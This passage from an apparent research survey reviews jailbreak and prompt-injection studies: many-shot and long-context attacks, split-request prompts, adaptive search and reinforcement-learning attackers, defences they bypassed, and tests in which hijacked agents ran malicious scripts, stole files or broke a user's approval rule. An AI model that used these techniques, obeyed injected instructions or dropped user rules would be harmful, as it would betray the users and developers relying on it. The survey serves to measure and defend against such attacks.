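Even these modest rates may be too high, because long prompts can make judges overcount successes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes this problem in a test with up to 256 examples. A confused model may repeat some of the harmful exchanges in the prompt without answering the request, and Llama Guard 3, a judge that looks for harmful content, can count the repetition as a success. Chen and colleagues used the same judge for their main results.

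Their defence adds one example of a refused request to the prompt, and it is much more effective when the example comes last. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success rate fell from 63.5% to 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end, after the attacker's request. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on Claude 2.0, where refusal examples placed before a 205-example attack reduced success only from 61% to 54%, whereas warnings placed both before and after it reduced success to 2%.

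Chen and colleagues argue that the attack works because each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data. They compared the model's internal representation of a single harmful request after 1 to 16 examples, and found that it moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. But if every example contributed an equal step, one refusal would have the same small effect wherever it appeared. The position effect therefore implies that the text closest to the reply has much more influence than the text before it.

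### Harmful examples or length alone

A many-shot prompt differs from an ordinary one in both content and length, and either could weaken refusal. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled prompts of the same total length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and found that attack success depended mainly on the length. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, one example repeated throughout, or meaningless text. On the Llama models, these replacements worked as well as varied harmful examples, and often better.

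Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor, but each of these experiments also kept a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt, telling the model to play a role in which it would comply. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted harmful examples at most lengths, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum. The experiments therefore show that filler can help a jailbreak that is already in the prompt, but are much weaker evidence that filler can jailbreak a model by itself.

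With the malicious instruction, attack success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window. Someone who tested only one length in between would have recorded close to the lowest rate and might have concluded that long prompts were safe.

Safety training may explain why harmless examples worked so well. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, it was less vulnerable to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained the Llama 3.1 models against many-shot attacks, which might have taught them to resist the usual form of the attack but not other long prompts.

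On Claude 2.0, the content of the examples mattered as well as the length of the prompt, since narrow examples about discrimination failed to produce deception.

### Explicit requests, inferred requests and reasoning

A cleaner way to test the effect of length is to place a harmful request in unrelated text, with no examples of compliance and no instruction to misbehave. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 100 AdvBench requests, using passages from old books as filler. Each prompt ended with a neutral question asking the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. In one condition, the harmful request appeared word for word. In the others, it was split into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, so the model had to infer it by combining them.

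| Harmful request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% safe | 96% safe | 95% safe |
| Split into fragments | 55% safe | 43% safe | 42% safe |

Length had little effect on requests stated in full. At 64,000 tokens, 14 of the 15 models replied safely at least 91% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Some of this safety may be accidental, because a reply also counted as safe if the model missed the request. When the researchers hid a harmless request in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed it correctly only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens.

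Splitting the request lowered the average safety rate by 45 percentage points without any filler, and adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13. Missed fragments cannot explain the drop, since gpt-oss-20b reconstructed harmless aims from fragments at least 95% of the time at every length. Individual models also differed from the average. When requests were split into four fragments, Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety rate fell from 84% to 42% as the filler grew, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next rose from 29% to 64%.

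More reasoning before the reply made safe responses much more common. With 64,000 tokens of filler, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 12% of the split requests at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no filler, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%. Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. It complied without recognising the harmful aim in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. In a further 10.0% of cases at high effort, it gave a warning and complied anyway.

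This result may not apply to many-shot attacks, which Fu and colleagues did not test. The prompts they tested hide the harmful aim, and extra reasoning gives the model a better chance of recognising it. A many-shot prompt states the final request openly, so recognising its aim is a smaller part of the problem.

### Agents with full contexts

An agent's context grows even without an attack. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot arm over hundreds of steps in one conversation. Each tool call adds its result to the context, and each observation adds an image. By the time the arm approaches an obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens may separate the current step from the instruction to avoid it.

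In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how context length affects refusal. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding in most tests. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

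Grok refused less often but was no more useful to an attacker, because its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens and its score on harmful ones also collapsed. An agent that neither refuses nor completes the task has both a low refusal rate and a low ASR. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying, although the effect was small. It stayed capable, and as padding increased from 0 to 50,000 tokens, its refusals fell slightly and its harmful-task scores rose.

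Agents can also lose track of a safety rule the user gave them. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 103 scenarios with no attacker. In one, the user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume the job, with or without repeating the rule. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

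| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

The failures came when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Either condition alone did little harm. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what these models can read. Real agents may do worse, because many of them compress old messages to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that compression aimed at keeping information relevant to the task can discard safety rules that have not yet come up.

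The agents in Shen and colleagues' tests failed because they overlooked a user's rule, whereas a many-shot attack overcomes a refusal that the developer trained into the model. Repeating the rule in the latest message nearly always prevented these failures. Repetition might not help against a many-shot attack, although placing a refusal example or a warning near the end of the many-shot prompt worked well.

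Hadeliya and colleagues did test trained refusals in agents, but with artificial padding such as random tokens, fiction and encyclopedia articles. Real tool results relate to the agent's own work and include its earlier actions, so they could weaken refusal either more or less than padding does. Neither study measured whether a long history makes an agent more likely to obey an indirect prompt injection. Anil and colleagues suggested that a third party could plant harmful material in a long document for a model to read, but they tested only prompts that the attacker sent directly.

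Researchers could fill these gaps by recording an agent's real work and inserting the same harmful request or injection after 5 steps in some runs and after 200 in others. Inserting harmless requests at the same points would show how much of any change in attack success came from the agent's declining ability to do the task.

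## Attackers that learn from feedback, and what success costs them

An adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise from one query to the next. By contrast, a many-shot attacker writes the whole prompt before the target model sees any of it. Best-of-N jailbreaking sends many prompts, but it scrambles the original request at random each time, regardless of the last reply.

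Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, so a thief who tries 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of opening it. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries.

The hazard can be measured per query as well as per turn. If the attacker replays one prompt, the hazard stays constant, and at 0.1% the chance of at least one success in 100 queries is 9.5%. If the hazard starts at 0.1% but feedback lets the attacker multiply it by 1.05 after each query, it reaches 12.5% by the hundredth query, and the chance of at least one success rises to 93%.

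Such gains require feedback that shows partial progress. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded is essentially searching at random. Their search program therefore receives the text of the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate model.

### The search loop

Adaptive attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes one or more prompts, sends them to the target, scores the replies, keeps the most promising prompts and revises them. Versions of the loop differ mainly in who or what proposes the next prompt and how the attacker stores what it learned from earlier queries.

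Human red teamers can use memory and judgement to work out why an attempt failed and invent an approach that isn't on any program's list. PAIR gives this job to a language model, which reads the target's last reply and its score, then rewrites the prompt. Everything the model has learned is in its conversation history, so a bad opening idea can waste a whole run.

TAP reduces this risk by turning the single line of attempts into a tree. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt, a judge scores the replies, and the program drops the weakest branches. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search works similarly. A model proposes eight new versions at a time, based on both high-scoring and randomly chosen earlier attempts. The program also keeps good prompts of different lengths and styles so it doesn't use its whole budget on variants of one idea.

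Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights so that the model is more likely to write the kinds of prompts that earned high scores. Its next search therefore starts with better guesses. Training can be expensive, but the attacker can train the model once and then use it on many goals.

### Twelve defences and their original claims

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Earlier evaluations had typically used stored attacks or general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence. The new attacks had much larger budgets. The evolutionary search could make 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case, and it could read the part of each defence's paper that explained the method. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with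 $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement-learning attacker broke several kinds of defence. It succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, a safety prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, and on 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading untrusted text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker bypassed it every time.

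The evolutionary search attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and messages an agent reads. It raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%.

The other seven defences are additions to an existing model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's task and flags any tool call that occurs in both runs.

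The table gives the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios that the search broke at least once within 800 queries, and the median number of queries in those it broke. The static attack, a template that comes with the benchmark, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
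|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

A tester who used only the static template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence. But the gap between 0% and 75% does not measure the value of feedback alone, because the search could also try hundreds of different texts. A control that tried the same number of texts without seeing any replies would separate the two effects.

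Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search's success from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Since most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, they suggest starting several in parallel. This would also help because results varied widely between runs.

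Knowing how a defence works can also raise the success rate. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about the defence. After the researchers described MELON to it, the attacker model soon wrote injections that behaved differently in the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

People collectively did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person broke every scenario, while the search broke 69%. But a scenario could have hundreds of competitors, whereas the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

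Even when attackers eventually succeed, the effort they need can vary widely. In one competition task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. The MELON defense cut this to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of 9. MELON did not lower the success rate on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, which was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it.

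### Six methods on the same agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared six methods on 80 AgentDojo task pairs, each combining a user's request with an attacker's goal. Two were static: a plain instruction and an instruction surrounded by random characters. The other four were two versions each of TAP and GCG. One version tailored an injection to a single task pair, and the universal version looked for wording that would work on many. The researchers ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

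On the small open-weight model Qwen3 4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of tests with tailored injections and 45.2% with universal ones. GCG reached only 23.0% and 24.1%, although it used the model's gradients and TAP used only the agent's output. Replacing GCG's gradient-guided changes with random ones, with the rest of the program unchanged, did not reduce its success. A tailored search took about 0.6 hours with TAP, compared with 1.5 with GCG.

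The quality of the attacker model mattered most for universal injections. On Qwen3 4B, TAP's universal injections succeeded in 10.7% of tests when GPT-5 Mini wrote them and 45.2% when GPT-5 did. The success rate for tailored injections rose only from 36.6% to 44.6%. Some attacker models refused to help, and a few wrote injections that warned the target it was under attack. A tester who uses a weak or reluctant attacker model may therefore overestimate the target's robustness.

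GPT-5 was much harder to break. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of tests and tailored TAP in 4.5%, but the universal injections broke 30% of the task pairs at least once across the four runs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. The tailored attack therefore succeeded more reliably on the pairs it did break.

The 30% for GPT-5 is well below the 75% that Nasr and colleagues measured on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, but both the targets and the budgets differ. The TAP tree had at most five levels and kept at most eight branches, each with three variations, which limited a run to about 120 candidates. The judge that guided TAP was also unreliable on GPT-5: only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded. The search stops once the judge's score is high enough, so false positives may have ended some runs too early.

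An attacker who cannot query the target has to develop attacks on another model, and how often those attacks transfer varies greatly. Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG injections on Qwen3 4B, but these succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The jailbreaks in *ContextualJailbreak* transferred better. Of 40 that had worked on gpt-oss-120b, 70% also worked on GPT-5, but only 17.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.7.

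### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports using reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

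OpenAI built a replica of the prompt injection arena from Dziemian and colleagues' work to test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published nine months earlier, humans had outperformed automated attackers. The new result is good evidence that automated attackers have improved, although the share of scenarios each side breaks also depends on how many attempts it makes.

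GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and practised in simulation on a close copy, where it could see the tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

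OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, counting each attempt separately. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one in 1,000 would succeed 39% of the time. The rate was also measured against an attacker whose methods the model had been trained to resist. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had also been trained on known attacks, though on a much narrower set. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol would be a harder test.

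### Success under different query limits

*ContextualJailbreak* shows that a larger budget helps more against some targets than others. Its attacker model invents a conversation that ends in the harmful request, and the program sends the whole conversation as one query. A judge scores the reply from 0 to 5 and gives written reasons, which the attacker model uses along with the scores to write later versions. The table gives the share of 50 HarmBench behaviours for which at least one attempt earned the required score.

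| Target | Score 4 or 5: 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Score 5: 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |

When success requires a score of 4, the success rate after ten attempts is nearly as high as after 100 for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, but less than half as high for gpt-oss-120b. Whether success rates seem to level off also depends on the required score. On Llama 3.1 70B, the share of behaviours with a fully harmful reply rose from 36% to 90% between ten and 100 attempts.

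In *ContextualJailbreak*, the second 50 attempts against gpt-oss-120b raised attack success by 16 percentage points at the lower threshold and 26 at the higher one. The paper concludes that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit, which holds for the weaker targets at the lower threshold but not for gpt-oss-120b.

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, measured similar curves at 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. Their attack, JSB, runs six searches in parallel. After each reply, a judge rates whether the model engaged with the request and how relevant, specific and complete the answer was. If the score improves, the attacker tries to improve whichever of specificity and completeness scored lower. Otherwise it switches strategy. Once a search has tried every strategy, it restarts from the best point any of the six has reached.

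On 100 AdvBench requests, JSB's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was 14% with five queries per request, 19% with ten and 31% with 40. On average, each of the first five queries added about three successes, each of the next five added one, and each of the last 30 added 0.4. If all requests had been equally hard and every query equally effective, the rate would have risen from 14% after five queries to 70% after 40. It rose less because JSB, although it learns from feedback, broke the easier requests first.

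On five open-weight models, JSB's average success rate rose only from 84.4% with 10 queries to 86.8% with 40. Part of this plateau comes from JSB's stopping rule, which ends the search once JSB's own judge gives a score of 0.7 out of 1. Raising that threshold to 0.8 increased the average success rate to 90.6%, with an average of 13 queries. A flat curve can therefore mean that the attack stopped early when more queries would have helped.

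The same experiments compared search methods using the same query limit and attacker model. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack builds up a library of strategies.

| Attack, ten queries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 2% | 22% | 39% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| TAP | 15% | 62% | 67% |
| JSB | 19% | 66% | 78% |

How an attacker used its ten queries could matter more than having extra ones. With ten queries, TAP broke 15% of the requests on Claude Haiku 5.5, more than seven times as many as PAIR, while JSB needed eight times as many queries to go from 14% to 31%. TAP and JSB differed by only four requests out of 100 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which could be chance.

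### Cost per success

A success rate leaves out what the attacker spent. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the two in an expected cost per success:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average amount spent on each goal, including the goals where the attack failed. This equals total spending divided by the number of successes. TRACE itself is a defence that trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies.

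In tests of the TRACE defence, AutoDAN-Turbo was limited to ten attempts per request. Against Llama 3.1 8B without the defence, it used an average of 3.5 attempts and succeeded on 90.8% of the requests. With the defence, it used an average of 8.0 and succeeded on 38.3%. The attack therefore needed $3.5/0.908$, or 3.9, attempts per success without TRACE and $8.0/0.383$, or 20.9, with it, which is about 5.4 times as many.

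For attackers who pay by the query, average spending divided by the success rate is more informative than either number alone. This ratio is also reliable if all goals are equally hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attacker stops after a success or after $k$ attempts, the average number of attempts is $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$. Dividing by the success rate, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives exactly $1/p$, regardless of $k$.

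When some goals are much harder than others, the average number of queries per success can depend heavily on the query limit. Suppose an attacker has ten goals, of which five succeed on the second query and five never succeed. With a limit of ten queries per goal, the attacker uses 60 queries for five successes, or 12 each. With a limit of 100, the same five successes take 510 queries, or 102 each. Neither average describes any of the goals, since each easy one takes two queries and the others can't be achieved with any number.

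Leaving out the failures has the opposite effect. In this example, it would give a figure of two queries and hide that half the goals were unbreakable. The median query counts from Nasr and colleagues have this problem. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search failed on 53% of the scenarios. Including the failures would raise the median above 800. Reporting the budget needed to break 25%, 50% and 75% of the goals, and marking any share the attacker never reached, would show the hard targets that a single average hides.

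Cost per success also becomes unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues divide the cost per success with a defence by the cost per success without it, and report ratios from 3.1 to 122 for the defence TRACE. The 122 comes from the ICON attack, which succeeded on only two of 120 behaviours. Against an earlier version of the defence, ICON succeeded on three and the ratio was 83.

### Expert hours for a universal jailbreak

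Cost per success is most useful when the attacker has to start again for each goal. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model, so most of the attacker's effort goes into finding it. If the search takes seven hours and the attacker then makes 1,000 requests, the search time averages about 25 seconds per request.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to break the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Breaking the newer system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than seven hours. AISI estimates that this was about 40 times the effort.

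This is a large improvement, but it comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into defences.

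Later results don't continue the steep rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

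FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the cost in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers jailbreaks for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and reports that their cost differs more than a hundredfold between four leading models. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, its testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, which is normally much more than a few hours of an expert's time would cost. The two results for GPT-5.6 can both be right, because OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI had reported before release, and the testers used different methods.

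OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure how many hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, because an expert can look for attacks outside the test set.

Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a technique could replace much of the expert's time with computing power and queries.

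## Measured success against agents that use tools

Since January 2025, government testers, competition organisers and model developers have published success rates for single and repeated attacks on agents that use tools. Most of these tests concern indirect prompt injection. Trends are hard to identify because the scenarios, attacks and safeguards have often changed along with the models.

### The first US hijacking tests

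CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. Each scenario paired a user's task with a planted instruction in one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, which cover office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. CAISI also added more damaging instructions to run an unknown program on the user's computer, steal data in bulk, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed all three kinds.

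The attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81% came from a joint exercise with red teamers from AISI. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the high score did not come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. An attacker may therefore need to know little about the victim's setup.

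CAISI then tested repeated attempts with five planted instructions, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

About a fifth of the scenarios did not break in 25 attempts. Practically all would have broken if each had a 57% chance of breaking on every attempt. Since the scenarios that did break produced all the successes behind the 57% average, they must have broken on roughly 71% of attempts. Most of them were so easy that one attempt would usually have been enough, and the other 24 attempts mainly found harder ones.

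CAISI also warns that an average over tasks doesn't show how serious each one is. The agent often downloaded and ran the malicious script, which could let an attacker launch further attacks from the user's machine. It stole and deleted the files much less often, but doing so even once would cause far more harm than sending many harmless emails.

### Two public competitions

Later in 2025, Gray Swan published results from a far larger test, a competition reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants sent about 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents. Only about 3% of the attacks succeeded, more than 60,000 in total, but participants compromised every agent.

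The company's 2026 competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, focused on indirect prompt injection and added two kinds of agent to those in the earlier competition. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email, shopping and home automation, 15 involved coding agents working in software repositories, and eight involved computer use, in which the agent looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They did not know which model they were attacking, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers, so differences in effort probably explain little of the gap between models.

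Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 324 attempts on each scenario would have broken about 30 of them. The successes were therefore concentrated in the weaker scenarios, although participants chose their own targets and may have neglected some scenarios.

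These rates are considerably lower because a successful attack must also meet conditions on the agent's final reply, such as hiding the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Opus 4.5 did so in about 2% of attempts, and fewer than a quarter of those also passed the check on the reply. An attacker who needs only one payment to go through may not care whether the user notices afterwards.

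Dziemian and colleagues plotted the total number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts, and the lines were roughly straight. ASR@k, by contrast, flattens as the easy scenarios run out. The competition total included successes in scenarios that other participants had already broken. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack but kept slightly altered ones, so a participant who found a good template could keep adding to the total. The straight lines therefore show that attackers kept succeeding at a steady rate, but not how soon they would break the remaining scenarios.

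Some lines became steeper. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, this coincided with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. The most successful template presented the agent's situation as a simulation that the injected text could control. With small changes of wording, it accounted for 63 attacks in the organisers' collection and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most widely effective templates each came from a single participant, so one good discovery can produce as many successful attacks as thousands of ordinary attempts.

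### Attacks that transfer between models

The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to measure how well attacks transfer. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Of the 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who has broken the strongest model can therefore probably use the same attack on others. A tester who collects attacks on a weak, cheap model and replays them on a strong one will measure a success rate close to zero, whatever the strong model's real weaknesses.

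Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain much of the transfer between models, since an attack has to be unusually good to break Opus 4.5 and should therefore do well on easier targets. Participants reused successful ideas from one model on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

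The replays also give some indication of how much the attacks depended on luck. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the model they had originally broken. By comparison, the Best-of-N prompts that Hughes and colleagues sent again worked only about 20% of the time.

The competition allowed only one turn, so participants could not respond to the agent's behaviour with a second message. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their separate filters, and most models ran without extended thinking, the reasoning a model does before it replies.

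### Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and computer use

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show that a single score for an agent can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

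The computer-use figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards stopped an attacker with 200 attempts in three more scenarios, but the attacker still succeeded in eight.

Both tests used Opus 4.6. The interface may account for some of the difference, because a computer-use agent has to pick out its task from screens that can mix trusted controls with messages, adverts and other people's text. But the tests also used different tasks and injections, so the results do not isolate the effect of the interface.

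### The Gray Swan benchmark and Claude Fable 5.1

Gray Swan turned the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which Anthropic used to test Claude Fable 5.1 later in 2026. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
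| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their dedicated protections against injection. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested the other companies' models in their publicly available form, with whatever safeguards they include.

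Fable 5.1's attack success rates are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 test runs. If the runs were independent, that count would be consistent with a true single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. At such low rates, success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, because repeated attempts rarely hit a scenario where an attack has already succeeded. By 15 attempts, the curves for Opus 5 and Fable 5 had started to flatten slightly, but Fable 5.1's had not, so these data cannot show where it would level off. Attacks on Opus 4.5 reached a 63% success rate, but those tests allowed 100 attempts and used an older benchmark, so a comparison with Fable 5.1 could not separate the effect of a better model from that of an easier test.

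The choice of attacks also favours the models in the table. Gray Swan selected attacks that had transferred well between models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that participants had not attacked in the competitions. Excluding the competition models makes the comparison fairer, because people wrote attacks specifically for them, but it also means that every model in the table faced attacks developed on other models. Attacks developed on weaker models hardly worked on Opus 4.5, so a low score may partly reflect the lack of attacks developed on a model as resistant as Fable 5.1.

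### Shade's coding attacks

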